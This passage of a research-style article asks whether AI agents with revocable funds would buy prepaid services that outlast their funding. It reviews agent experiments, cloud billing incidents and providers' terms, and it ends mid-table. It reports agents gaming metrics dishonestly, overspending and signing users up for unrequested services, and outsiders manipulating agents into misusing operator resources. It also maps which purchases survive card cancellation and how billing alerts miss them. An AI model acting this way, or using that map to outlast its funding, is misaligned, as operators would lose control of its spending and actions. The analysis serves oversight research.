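Three experiments in 2026 came closer to testing revocable funds by giving agents real money for only a few days. Two were by Bottleneck Labs. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gave an agent called Saul $350 and 24 hours to expand a small business with an iPhone app. *7 AI models ran real businesses* then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible.

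The third experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had agents invent and run 15 businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses. Every business lost between $18 and $503.

| Experiment | Length | Starting money | Left at the end |
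|---|---|---|---|
| Saul (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 24 hours | $350 | $250.50 (72%) |
| Seven models | 72 hours | $2,100 | $1,740.20 (83%) |
| Fifteen businesses | 77 hours | $15,000 | about $12,260 (82%) |

The agents did not spend all the money they had. This was expected in the last two experiments, where their goal was to make money. But Saul also left $250.50 in the bank, even though unspent money would count for nothing under its instructions, according to 褚's Chinese-language article *GPT-5.6当老板* (2026). Those instructions created almost exactly the expiring budget described in the theory.

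However, Saul had trouble making payments. The system for issuing virtual cards was broken, Saul's login for another card had expired, and it could not authenticate a bank payment. It also failed to set up advertisements with Apple and Meta. The whole fall in its balance came from a $99.50 campaign to recruit 50 testers for the app. It might have spent more if more payments had gone through. The instructions also stated that results after the deadline would be invalid, so a long prepaid term would have been as worthless as leftover cash. One run under these conditions is weak evidence against the expiring-budget explanation.

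In the seven-model experiment, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that checked the quality of software projects and advertised it by email. When it reached its first email provider's sending limit, it subscribed to a second, Mailjet, and sent another 113 emails before the account was temporarily blocked. Even a one-month subscription would have lasted ten times as long as the 72-hour run. But the agent had an immediate use for the subscription, and nothing about the purchase suggests that it was planning for the time after its funding ended.

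Domain purchases are just as hard to interpret. Each of the 15 businesses had its own domain, but the minimum term is one year, over 100 times as long as the 77 hours. Domains would therefore suit an experiment on commitment length only if the agent could choose between one year and several.

An agent may also be unwilling to sign up for services at all. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. It made no sales and lost the least money on average, $89 per business. An operator who saw only its low spending might think it was frugal, when it spent little partly because it would not enter into agreements.

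None of these agents had to pay for its own computing power. Saul had unlimited use of its model. In the seven-model experiment, running the models cost about $2,800, which Bottleneck Labs counted separately from the $360 that the agents spent from their accounts. Even an agent inclined to keep itself running therefore had little reason to buy a server. Most of the seven also spent much of their time in deliberate pauses, one lasting over 40 hours, so a shortage of computing time did not limit them.

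### When the money or the time runs out

According to the resource argument, an agent might prepare for losing its funding. The clearest test would be to observe an agent that knows it will lose its funding and still has money to spend.

In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run of the original Vending-Bench, the agent wrongly believed that its business was about to fail, after trying to stock the machine before its orders arrived and misunderstanding the bankruptcy rules. It searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that it was closing the business and then tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee continued. Backlund and Petersson present this as a breakdown. The agent tried to close the business with money still in the account, so it was not trying to keep it going no matter what. This was a single run, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

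Saul faced a more explicit threat. Its instructions said the company would close for good and its assets would be sold unless revenue and user numbers grew significantly within the 24 hours. Saul changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours and eventually made it free. It also designed the tester campaign to give testers an incentive to pay for the app, which would have made the figures look better. The pressure led Saul to pursue the result it was judged on, by dishonest means if necessary, but Bottleneck Labs does not describe it as trying to secure resources for later.

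In both cases the threat was to a business, which could close without the agent losing anything it needed to run, though its task would end. By contrast, a website called build or die let agents run on a deposit and stopped them when it was used up. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 stopped agents with their last messages. Several of these messages are about unfinished work, such as an email list that one agent had planned to use. Another agent had spent its time writing the date to a file, reading it back and sleeping for five minutes.

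These messages are anecdotes, and the list is a biased sample because it would omit any agent that had found a way to keep running. It also mixes agents that ran out of money with some that their users stopped. Finding out whether any agents prepaid for services as their deposits ran low would require the full record of purchases, including those of surviving agents.

Preparing for a loss of funding would matter less to an agent that could earn its own income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that pay for their own operation, found limited evidence that agents could do this for long. The 15 losses in December are consistent with that, though 77 hours is a short time to build a business. For now, an agent that lost access to its operator's money would probably depend mostly on what it had already bought.

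### Persuasion by sellers and strangers

An agent might commit to a long term because somebody talked it into it. The onion contract shows how little persuasion this can take. In another round of Project Vend, Anthropic handed the agents to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried to exploit them. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

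Anthropic added a chief executive agent to its office shop to prevent this sort of thing. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the new agent still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shop's original agent, and Anthropic found that the two shared many weaknesses. An operator who asks a second agent to approve annual contracts may have the same problem. Making the shop's original agent follow a checklist worked better, because it had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request.

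In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a related weakness on a larger scale. They wrote 900 requests covering 300 situations in which an outsider tries to get an agent to use its operator's resources for the outsider's purposes. The resources included graphics processors, usage quotas and cloud budgets. Each test ran in a simulated environment that recorded the agent's actions. The outsiders succeeded in 70.0% of cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 89.6% with GPT-5.5. The rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max fell in between.

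For quotas, running time and budgets alone, outsiders' requests for an agent to use the resource on their behalf succeeded between 79% and 94% of the time. Success rates were 62 to 84 percentage points lower when outsiders asked for the resource itself. In one setup, a check on who was asking, carried out before the agent started work, cut the success rate from 84.1% to 23.6%. The agents still completed 89.3% of authorised tasks, compared with 90.4% without the check.

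Zeng and colleagues studied deliberate attacks. An ordinary sales page that recommends the annual plan is much milder, so their results don't show how often an agent would accept that recommendation. The results do show that a purchase may reflect someone else's goals rather than the agent's or the operator's. A test of the agent's motives has to rule this out.

It is harder to find out what agents buy when they choose for themselves. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded spare belongings on behalf of the company's staff, and one user let an agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Servers were presumably not for sale, so this is hardly evidence that the agent was indifferent to computing power.

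### A test of term choice

A direct test could be quite simple. Suppose an agent manages a project that needs a server and will last a year unless the operator cancels it. The agent has $600 and can rent the server for $50 a month or pay for a year in advance. The experimenter changes three things from run to run:

- The year costs either $360 or $600.
- The operator announces a chance of cancellation of either 2% or 20% each month.
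- Any money left at the end either returns to the operator or lapses, so that nobody benefits from it.

This makes eight combinations. In each, the agent can use the $600 for as long as the project lasts, because without that guarantee it might buy the year just to make sure the project could finish. The agent also knows that cancellation takes away its remaining money but leaves a prepaid server running.

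The formula for expected monthly payments gives the cheaper choice for the operator whenever leftover money returns:

| Price of the year | Chance of cancellation per month | Expected cost of paying monthly | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360 | 2% | $538 | Year |
| $360 | 20% | $233 | Month |
| $600 | 2% | $538 | Month |
| $600 | 20% | $233 | Month |

A careful buyer would choose the year only in the first row. An agent that also chooses it in the second may be responding to the discount and ignoring the risk. In the last two rows, which have no discount, an agent that buys the year only when leftover money lapses is probably using up an expiring budget. An agent that buys the year even when the money would return, and does so more often at 20% than at 2%, looks more like one trying to keep the server after the project has ended.

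Another condition would check that last interpretation. The experimenter tells the agent that the provider will delete the server as soon as the operator cancels, so a prepaid year gives the agent nothing after cancellation. If a higher risk of cancellation still makes the agent buy the year more often, it has probably misunderstood the risk, perhaps by treating it as a reason to secure the server for the project. If the effect disappears, the agent was more likely buying server time that would outlast its funding.

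If the agent has no use for the time after the project ends, its choice of monthly payments would reveal little about how an agent with other goals would pay. Some runs could therefore give it a second goal that continues after the project, such as keeping a public archive online.

The experimenter should show the two offers in random order, with neither preselected, to keep sales tactics out of the results. A separate round could preselect the annual plan or add a message recommending it. The difference between the rounds would measure how much defaults and persuasion lengthen the subscriptions agents choose.

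An experiment needs about 82 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% rate of annual purchases from a 40% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Each run counts towards all three comparisons (price, risk and returned money), so 21 runs in each of the eight combinations, or 168 in total, would be enough to measure the overall effect of each factor. The comparison that best identifies an agent trying to outlast its funding uses only the runs with an undiscounted year and returned money, so it would need 82 runs at each level of risk. The wording of the task should vary between runs, because repeating one prompt mostly measures how the model reacts to that prompt.

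This is more runs than the simulated shops had, but each needs only one purchase, whereas a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The experimenter could then repeat a smaller version with real cards and cheap servers to see whether real money changes the choice. In some runs the operator would actually cancel, and the experimenter would record whether the agent mentioned the remaining paid term, deleted the server or kept using it.

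## Reported cases of AI agents buying cloud services

Operators already give agents access to cloud accounts for ordinary work, and some have been surprised by what the agents ordered. In May 2026 an agent reportedly ran up an Amazon bill of $6,531 in about a day, probably on servers rented by the hour. In September a reporter described another agent that had signed a software executive up for Amazon services he never requested. Too little is known about that case to tell whether it involved a longer commitment.

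### Five large servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a private network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) includes messages from an agent that tried to join the network on 9 May. The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network. It had until the following week, when its AWS key would expire. It asked the volunteers who run DN42 to register it, and they told it to read the instructions and get its user's permission to do the work itself.

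The agent proposed scanning the network every hour from five large AWS servers. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), each server had 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. The agent also ordered load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers, and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. It argued that this capacity would make the scans quick and therefore unobtrusive, though many DN42 members have connections of one gigabit per second or less.

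The plan could not have worked on any budget. The agent wanted to scan about 2^120 addresses, and one DN42 member estimated that scanning just 2^64 would take it on the order of a thousand years. Others thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough for the job.

By then the servers were already running. The agent reminded the volunteers that the servers were "consuming credits with each passing hour", according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's. But Lan Tian describes a silent consensus among the volunteers to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's AWS money. They asked it for pointless calculations and sent it to a web page of random words, which may have added to the bill.

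After about a day, the operator noticed charges on their card and stopped the agent. They then emailed the DN42 mailing list to ask for donations towards a bill of $6,531.30. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator blamed the cost on a deployment template, which AWS can use to create a set of servers and other services in one step. The agent had applied the template repeatedly, and AWS created another set each time.

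The hourly credits and the duplicated servers both suggest metered billing, in which the customer pays for the time used. The $6,531 covered about a day of computing power and left no prepaid time afterwards. The same amount would have rented the $5 server for almost 109 years. Stopping the agent does not delete its servers, however, and the operator's message to the volunteers mentions only the agent. Any servers still running would have kept adding to the bill.

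The agent's deadline makes this case more relevant to revocable funds. An agent that expects to lose access within a week has a reason to pay for server time in advance, but this one seems to have rented by the hour. The servers would have kept running after its key expired, and the provider would have kept charging the operator's card while the agent could no longer turn them off.

The deadline is a little odd, since AWS keys normally either expire within 36 hours or last indefinitely. Perhaps the operator planned to delete the key by hand, or the agent misunderstood what it had been told.

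Outsiders cannot check most of the story. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, notes that the agent's original request requires a login to view and that the public archive lacks the email about the bill. The only evidence for the refund is the operator's statement. On the first day, one DN42 member suspected a scam but could not see what anyone would gain from it. One possible gain is the donations that were requested, payable in cryptocurrency. The story is still plausible, because an agent could easily apply a template too many times, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

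### A repair that came with a sign-up

The second case is much less well documented. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent fixed it but also signed Posta up for AWS services he had not requested. Posta was not sure what else it had changed.

In the DN42 case, the operator had given the agent access to AWS and a task that needed a server, but the agent ordered too much. Posta had asked for a repair, so any new cloud service was outside the task. A spending limit would have helped in the DN42 case but might not have helped in Posta's, since signing up for a cloud service can be free until the customer uses it.

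Smith's account does not name the services or give their prices. If AWS charged only for use, Posta would have owed little or nothing more once he turned the services off. If the agent had accepted a one-year commitment, cancelling a card would not have ended it. The case shows that an agent may sign up with a provider without being asked, but not that it will choose a long-term commitment.

Solo.io also stands to gain from the story. Smith presents it as one of three experiences that led the company to build agentdesktop, a free tool for monitoring and restricting agents on employees' computers. Solo.io plans to build a paid product on top of the tool. *Solo.io Extends Agentic Governance to the Desktop with agentdesktop* (2026), which announced the tool's launch, does not mention the incident. The story may still be true, but a first-hand account from Posta with a copy of the bill would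 be much stronger evidence.

### Thieves also expect to lose their funding

People who pay with stolen cards are like an agent with revocable funds, because the card stops working once its owner or the bank notices. Fraudsters rented servers with stolen cards long before AI agents existed. Some automated the process, opening accounts in bulk to mine cryptocurrency and abandoning them when the payments failed.

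A prepaid year of server time is likely to last longer if an agent buys it with its operator's permission than if a thief buys it with a stolen card. When the cardholder disputes the thief's charge, the provider stands to lose the money and has a strong reason to shut the server down. Canceling an agent's card does not reverse earlier payments, so it gives the provider no such reason.

Thieves may not want a long commitment. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month until it received a $14,000 charge for one day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot it expected to cost less than $100, but its keys gave access to every model on the service.

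Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect at Regula quoted by InfoQ, says such keys attract thieves because access to an AI model is easier to exploit than access to ordinary servers. Thieves can run up thousands of dollars of model usage almost at once and resell it, whereas with servers they still have to find a way to make money, such as mining cryptocurrency for days.

A buyer who expects to be cut off can thus either secure something that lasts or use as much as possible immediately. The theory of expiring budgets covers both responses. An agent with a few days of funding left might buy a year of server time, or it might send far more requests to a language model than its task needs. The extra requests can be expensive, but they leave the agent nothing to use later unless it saves the results.

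### When the bill is the alarm

The table shows what is known about the three purchases. It includes the stolen keys only for comparison, because no agent is known to have bought anything in that case.

| | DN42 servers | Posta's sign-up | Stolen keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The operator, by card | Unknown | The agency, by card |
| What they paid for | Five large servers and related services, duplicated repeatedly | Unnamed AWS services | Use of Claude models |
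| Billing | Probably by the hour | Unknown | By use |
| How they found out | Card charges | Unknown | Card charge |
| How it ended | The operator stopped the agent | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refund | $4,637 off the bill, according to the operator | Unknown | Unknown |

In both cases with a known bill, the card charge revealed the spending. AWS offers budget alerts, but as Kelly explains, it updates the billing data they use at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour, so an alert that came 12 hours late would have allowed about $3,300 of extra spending, or about half the bill, but could still have prevented the rest. It is not known whether the operator had set up any alerts, so the case does not show that alerts failed.

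An alert is less useful for a prepaid purchase. The agent spends the full $360 for a year of server time at once, so a warning 12 hours later comes too late to prevent the charge. The operator can then only delete the server or ask for a refund, which depends on the provider's terms.

AWS records an order for a new server within minutes, which allows faster alerts. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who made the agency's case public, recommends an alert whenever someone starts a large server. He also suggests blocking expensive types of server. Either measure could have caught the DN42 agent on its first order, but they are not designed to catch the purchase of a Reserved Instance, which does not start a server.

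Even a well-chosen alert may not work. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) reports that a reader of The Register, a technology news site, ran up $30,141.33 in Bedrock charges in April while trying out Claude. The reader had turned on AWS's detection of unusual costs 33 days before first using Bedrock. It was supposed to send a warning when costs were at least $100 and 40% above normal, but apparently did not cover this kind of use. This was also overspending, and there is no sign that an agent bought anything.

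### Quiet purchases

These cases cannot show how often agents buy things nobody requested, because that would require knowing how many agents have access to cloud accounts and what all of them bought. Companies may not know how many such agents even their own staff use. Smith cites a March 2026 survey for Okta, which sells identity software, in which 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools their employer had not approved, while 90% of executives were confident they knew which tools their organisation was running.

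The agents' motives are also unclear. The operator's explanation about the template and the agent's unworkable plan both suggest that the DN42 agent made a mistake, though it could have been hoarding computing power. For Posta's agent, even the basic facts are missing. A developer with full records can learn more. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic found biased reasoning and a reckless pursuit of the task when it investigated a misconfigured security test in which Claude Mythos 5 spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency. To judge why an agent chose an annual plan, an operator would similarly need the agent's reasoning and the offers it rejected, as well as the receipt.

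The biggest gap in the reported cases is probably purchases that nobody noticed. A $6,531 bill is hard to miss, but a $120 domain or a $99 annual subscription can pass as an ordinary business expense. Even if an operator used the same alert settings as The Register's reader and they worked perfectly, a $360 server purchase would trigger a warning only if normal spending over the period was $900 or less, because $360 is 40% of $900. An eight-year domain registration costing $96 would never trigger one, however little the operator normally spent.

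Long-term purchases are also easier to miss because they produce fewer charges. An operator who overlooks a monthly subscription on one card statement may catch it on the next, but a ten-year domain registration appears only once. If operators mostly discover unwanted purchases from their card statements, published cases will overrepresent large metered bills and underrepresent small purchases with long terms. The lack of long prepaid purchases among these cases is therefore only weak evidence that agents rarely make them.

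## How long prepaid services keep running under providers' terms

Cancelling an agent's card can stop one prepaid server within weeks but leave another running for a full year, depending mainly on whether the provider has anything left to bill after the purchase. If a later bill goes unpaid, the provider may shut down the whole account, including services the customer has already paid for. When there is nothing more to bill, the cancellation may have no effect until the prepaid term ends.

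Providers' contracts and help pages are the best evidence of how long prepaid services keep running, but they show what a provider may do, not how fast it acts. According to *Late Payments* by DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers, an account with an unpaid bill becomes past due, is then suspended and may finally lose its resources permanently. DigitalOcean publishes no fixed timetable for these stages, though an earlier version of its help page gave a limit of 14 days for suspended accounts. Any date that an operator works out from such terms is therefore the earliest or latest they permit, not a forecast of when the provider will act.

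### Discounts that need an open account

An AWS Reserved Instance lowers the price of a machine that runs in an ordinary AWS account. The AWS customer agreement, updated in June 2026, requires that account to have a valid form of payment. AWS bills the account every month for whatever the reservation does not cover, such as storage. If the usual card fails, AWS may charge any other valid payment method on the account, so cancelling the agent's card may not stop the charges when a second card is on file. If no payment goes through, AWS may suspend the account as soon as it gives notice, and may end the agreement if the bill is still unpaid 30 days later.

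Prepaying for the reservation does not prevent this. Under AWS's May 2026 service terms, customers get back the unused part of an upfront fee only if AWS withdraws the product or ends the agreement without cause, and an unpaid bill counts as cause. An agent that had prepaid $360 for a year's discount could lose the remaining months over an unpaid $2 storage charge.

Suspension also makes it harder for the operator to clean up. In its guide to reactivating suspended accounts, AWS warns that neither the customer nor AWS support staff can delete resources while the account is suspended. Services usually come back within minutes once somebody pays the debt by card, so a person or agent with the login and a new card could restart them. If nobody pays within 30 days, AWS closes the account. After another 60 days, the closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the contents. An operator who wants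 a program gone sooner may have to pay the bill, delete the machine and then close the account.

Google Cloud sells one-year and three-year plans that require no prepayment. Customers commit to paying for a set amount of computing power at a lower price, and Google bills them monthly whether or not they use it. They can extend a one-year plan to just under three years and a three-year plan to just under six. Google holds capacity for them only if they also make a reservation. If the operator cancels the card, the agent has no prepaid time left, but the operator may still owe years of monthly fees. Projects without a payment history don't qualify, so an agent could not buy a plan on the day it opened its first account.

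A failed payment at Google can also stop services that the customer has paid for separately. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* explains that when Google suspends a billing account, it stops every service in every project linked to that account. The customer loses access to Gemini models too, even with prepaid credits left.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, works in much the same way. Microsoft describes a reservation as a pricing benefit for matching resources. Reservations last one or three years, but Microsoft can disable the underlying subscription over an unpaid bill. It then cancels the service and deletes the data 90 days later, according to *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*. Some agents may be unable to pay for Azure at all, because Microsoft does not accept virtual or prepaid cards for it, and the cards that Mercury issues to agents are virtual.

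### Terms that survive the loss of other funding

Huawei Cloud's *When Are the Pay-per-Use Resources Released After Test Coupons Are Used Up?* covers customers who have used up their test coupons and have neither a credit card nor a spending quota. Their yearly and monthly resources keep running if they have already taken effect, but Huawei ends their reserved instances. It freezes their pay-per-use machines for 15 days and then releases them.

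The rule covers coupons, and Huawei might handle a failed card or a disputed payment differently. Still, a year of server time can continue after the funding is withdrawn, while a year of discounts from the same company can end. An agent that wanted to keep running after losing its funding would do better with the fixed-term server, even if the reservation were cheaper.

Hyperbolic does not let customers end a reserved server early, so an operator may be unable to undo an agent's purchase of one, even with full access to the account. The operator could still log in and remove the agent's programs, but could not take the usual step of deleting the server.

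A reserved server at Hyperbolic can keep running after its term ends. Unless the customer has turned off a setting called Reservation Protection, the server switches to hourly billing and runs on the remaining balance. Hyperbolic's compute credits never expire, so an agent could leave money in the account for this purpose. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, a $100 balance would add 50 hours. Hyperbolic also warns that it may end running servers when the balance reaches zero, and it makes no explicit exception for reserved ones, so a server might be ended before its prepaid term is over.

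AWS rents out graphics processors for fixed periods as Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a block lasts from one to 182 days and can start up to eight weeks after purchase, so the commitment can last up to 238 days. Customers cannot cancel, change or resell a block, or get a refund.

AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* explains that the charge goes through between five minutes and 12 hours after the order. If the payment fails, AWS releases the block. An operator who cancels the card within the hour may therefore undo the purchase, but by the next morning it is probably too late. Once the block is paid for, the only further charge for the machines themselves is for the operating system, if the customer picks one that carries a fee. A Capacity Block therefore depends much less on the card than a Reserved Instance with monthly payments does, though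 the account still has to remain open.

Google's closest equivalent defers more of the cost. Under Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, a customer can reserve GPUs for up to 90 days and pays nothing until the period starts. Disks and IP addresses cost extra. The customer can cancel while the start is more than 30 days away, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least four days away. After that, the customer is committed, but the agent still holds no prepaid time because Google charges for the machines only after providing them.

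### Why metered services stop late

A provider that bills by use learns that the money is gone only after it has measured the use, calculated the charge and tried to collect it. Services keep running in the meantime, and the operator usually owes for the extra time.

Alibaba Cloud's *Overdue payments* lists different delays before suspension for different services on its AI platform. For its data science servers, Alibaba issues a bill every hour, usually two to three hours after use, and stops the servers as soon as a payment is overdue. For its machine learning design tool, the bill typically comes within four hours of the end of the billing cycle, and the service continues for 24 hours after that. If the cycle is one day and the account runs out of money just as the cycle begins, the agent could keep working for about 52 hours: 24 until the cycle ends, four until the bill arrives and 24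 more before suspension.

Google Cloud's cost reports and budget alerts usually take up to a day to reflect new use, and sometimes longer. Even after Google suspends an account, machines may keep running for a short time while they are being shut down, and the customer has to pay for that time.

Other providers deliberately let customers keep some access after a late payment or cancellation. When a payment is late, DigitalOcean stops the customer from creating new resources but leaves existing ones running until suspension, when it powers them down. An agent could therefore keep using its server but not rent another. Customers who pay OpenAI after use keep their access until the end of the calendar month in which they cancel. If an operator cancels on 3 January, the agent has four more weeks of access unless somebody deletes its API key. OpenAI advises customers who want no further charges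 to stop sending requests, but this does not help an operator whose agent keeps sending them.

Software subscriptions can have longer delays. Customer.io sells a tool for sending marketing messages. According to its *Payment Problems*, if a customer's card fails and the company hears nothing for 10 days, it locks users out but keeps running their campaigns. It closes the account after 30 days without payment. For about 20 days, then, an agent's campaign could keep sending messages while its operator, on logging in, saw only a page asking for a new card. Companies that pay for a full year upfront would not face this until renewal, but those paying for an annual contract in monthly instalments could face it the next month.

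These delays last hours or weeks, so they matter less than a prepaid year. They matter most for expensive services. Fifty-two hours at the DN42 agent's average rate of $272 an hour would cost about $14,000.

### Ten years of a domain, plus 80 days

The registrar that sells a domain name buys it from a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, such as .com. Most rules on early deletion concern the money that passes between the two.

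If a registrar deletes a name within five days of registration, the registry credits the fee to the registrar, according to Identity Digital's *Grace Periods Explained*. The registrar decides whether to pass any of this on to the customer. ICANN limits the credits to prevent domain tasting, in which people register names, try them for a few days and return them for free. DNS Belgium's *Domain lifecycle* gives the monthly limit as 50 deletions or 10% of the registrar's net new registrations, whichever is greater.

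Deleting a name after the five days earns no credit for the original registration, but it still stops the name from working. The name enters a 30-day redemption period, during which the registrar can restore it, and then spends five days pending deletion before anyone can register it. A registry's life-cycle diagram on ICANN's site shows that the website and email stop working when redemption starts, so the operator doesn't have to wait 35 days for the deletion to have an effect.

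If nobody deletes the domain name before it expires, the registry automatically renews it for a year under the schedule in Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*, and the registrar has 45 days to cancel the renewal. The name may keep working during that time. Including the redemption and deletion periods, it can take up to 80 days for the name to become available again. Some endings, including .uk and .io, fall outside ICANN's rules. DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference* warns that some names of this kind disappear as soon as they expire.

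Reversing the payment for a domain does not in itself delete the name or change who holds it. ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* recognises that the person paying may not be the registrant. If the customer's bank takes the money back within the first five days, the registrar can delete the name and recover its fee from the registry. After that, the registrar will probably bear the loss, which gives it a reason to suspend the name or take it over if its contract allows this. The outcome therefore depends on the registrar, and a successful dispute may not take a website offline.

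A domain registration is of little use without name servers, the computers that browsers consult to find the machine behind a name. The registrar or a cloud provider may supply them. If a cloud provider supplies them and then suspends the customer's account, the name stays registered, but visitors can't use it to reach the agent's server, even if that server is still running at another company.

### Credits and shared balances

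Like OpenAI's credits, Google Cloud's Gemini credits last a year and are generally non-refundable, but they are less secure because they become unusable if the billing account is suspended. An agent that bought $100 of each and also rented a metered server from Google might lose the Gemini credits first if the server bill went unpaid, even if it was spending them slowly.

Credits bought through a reseller can also run down when the customer sends no requests. DigitalOcean's *Serverless Inference — Prepayment Terms* cover access to AI models, including some that other companies host. Most customers must keep a positive prepaid balance and have no unpaid bills to send requests. The terms set no expiry date for the balance and rule out refunds, but the customer's other services can also draw on the balance.

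If an agent keeps $100 in such an account and rents a server there for $50 a month, the server alone could use up the balance in two months. Customers also owe for any use DigitalOcean measures after the balance reaches zero. Adding money may not restore access to the models. If the account owes $100 and somebody adds $50, DigitalOcean puts all of it towards the debt and continues to block requests.

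An agent is easier to stop when it buys everything from one provider, because one unpaid bill can end both its server and its access to a model. If it spreads its purchases over several companies, each service has to run out separately, and the operator has to find them all.

### Returning a purchase or disputing the charge

A refund does not always end the service. With an AWS Savings Plan, a customer commits to spending a certain amount per hour for one or three years. According to *Returning a purchased Savings Plan*, AWS refunds upfront charges in full if the customer returns the plan within seven days of purchase. But the customer's machines keep running after the return, and AWS bills for them at its ordinary, higher rates unless another plan covers them. To stop the agent, the operator has to delete the machines as well.

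The plan must also be returned in the same calendar month, measured in UTC. A plan bought at 9 p.m. UTC on the last day of the month must be returned within three hours. Commitments of up to $100 an hour are eligible, which comes to about $2.6 million over three years, so an operator could undo a very large mistake if somebody noticed it that week.

Reserved Instances have no such return period. The customer can offer one for resale only if more than a month of the term is left and, for card purchases, at least 30 days have passed since the upfront payment. AWS pays the proceeds only into a US bank account the customer has registered with it. Resale also depends on finding a buyer, so it is an uncertain way to recover money.

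Microsoft is more generous and refunds reservations in proportion to the days left. It currently charges no fee, though it says it may charge 12% in future. If a $360 one-year reservation had gone through, returning it two days later would refund about $358, or less if the price had since fallen. Only somebody with owner or administrator rights over the reservation can return it, and the money goes to the original card. An operator who has replaced the card has to contact support.

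Microsoft limits cancelled commitments to $50,000 in any 12 months. In one of its examples, a customer with a three-year reservation at $3,000 a month, or $108,000 in total, cannot cancel until the 20th month, when $58,000 of the commitment has been spent. Exchanges have no such limit, and they can lengthen or shorten a commitment. While its card still worked, an agent might exchange a one-year reservation on a large machine for a three-year reservation on a smaller one, as long as the new reservation cost at least as much as what remained of the old one.

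Cancellation periods for software are even shorter. According to AWS, buyers on its software marketplace can cancel a public contract themselves within 48 hours but have to ask the seller for the refund. For other contracts, they need the seller's help with both the cancellation and the refund. Microsoft gives a full refund on software reservations for virtual machines within 72 hours and allows no cancellation afterwards. If an agent made either purchase on a Friday evening and its operator first looked at the account on Monday morning, the operator would have missed AWS's 48-hour limit but would still be within Microsoft's 72 hours.

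When none of these routes is open, the operator may ask the bank to reverse the charge. Google Cloud says it corrects the customer's account if it agrees that the charge was wrong. If it disagrees and the bank sides with Google, the customer gets no money back and the account stays active. If the bank sides with the customer instead, the account ends up with an overdue balance, which the customer has to pay to continue the service.

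If the operator disputes a charge and wins over Google's objection, the agent's services could stop, because Google may restrict or suspend accounts with overdue balances. The operator's own projects could stop too if they share the account. But the operator may lose the dispute, because Google describes the process as one for unauthorised charges, and the agent had permission to spend.

### The terms compared

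The table gives the main rules. A dash means that the terms described above give no answer.

| Service | Longest term | If the card fails | Time to put it right | Refund or cancellation | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS reservation | 3 years | AWS may suspend the account | 30 days, then the account closes | None, but resale is possible after 30 days | A machine, storage and an account in good standing |
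| AWS Savings Plan | 3 years | As above | As above | Full refund within 7 days in the same month | As above |
| AWS Capacity Block | 182 days | AWS releases the block if the upfront payment fails | Up to 12 hours | None | An operating system, which may carry a fee |
| Microsoft reservation | 3 years | Microsoft may disable the subscription | Data deleted 90 days after the service ends | Proportional, up to $50,000 a year | A machine and an active subscription |
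| Google Cloud commitment | Just under 6 years | Google may stop all services | – | None during the term | A machine |
| Google Cloud GPU reservation | 90 days | As above | – | Cancellation only before the start, with conditions | Disks and internet addresses |
| Huawei Cloud yearly or monthly server | – | Keeps running when test funding ends | – | – | – |
| Hyperbolic reserved server | – | Already paid for, but a zero balance may be a risk | 30 days for separate storage | Customer cannot end it early | A balance for separate storage |
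| DigitalOcean server | No fixed term | Runs while past due, stops on suspension | No fixed timetable | No refunds | – |
| Domain under ICANN's rules | 10 years | No effect until renewal | Up to 45 days, then 30 days to restore it | Credit to the registrar within 5 days | Name servers and a machine to point to |
| OpenAI and Anthropic credits | 1 year | OpenAI's remain usable | – | OpenAI in narrow cases, Anthropic none | A program to send requests |
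| DigitalOcean model balance | No expiry stated | Usable while positive | None once it reaches zero | None | No unpaid bills |
| Software subscription | Set by the seller | At Customer.io, lockout after 10 days | Closure after 30 days | 48 or 72 hours on some marketplaces | Varies |

### When the $580 of purchases would end

To put dates on the example, suppose the agent bought everything on 1 January 2027 and the operator cancelled the card on 3 January. The server's end date depends on what exactly its $360 price covered:

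| Purchase | Assumption | End |
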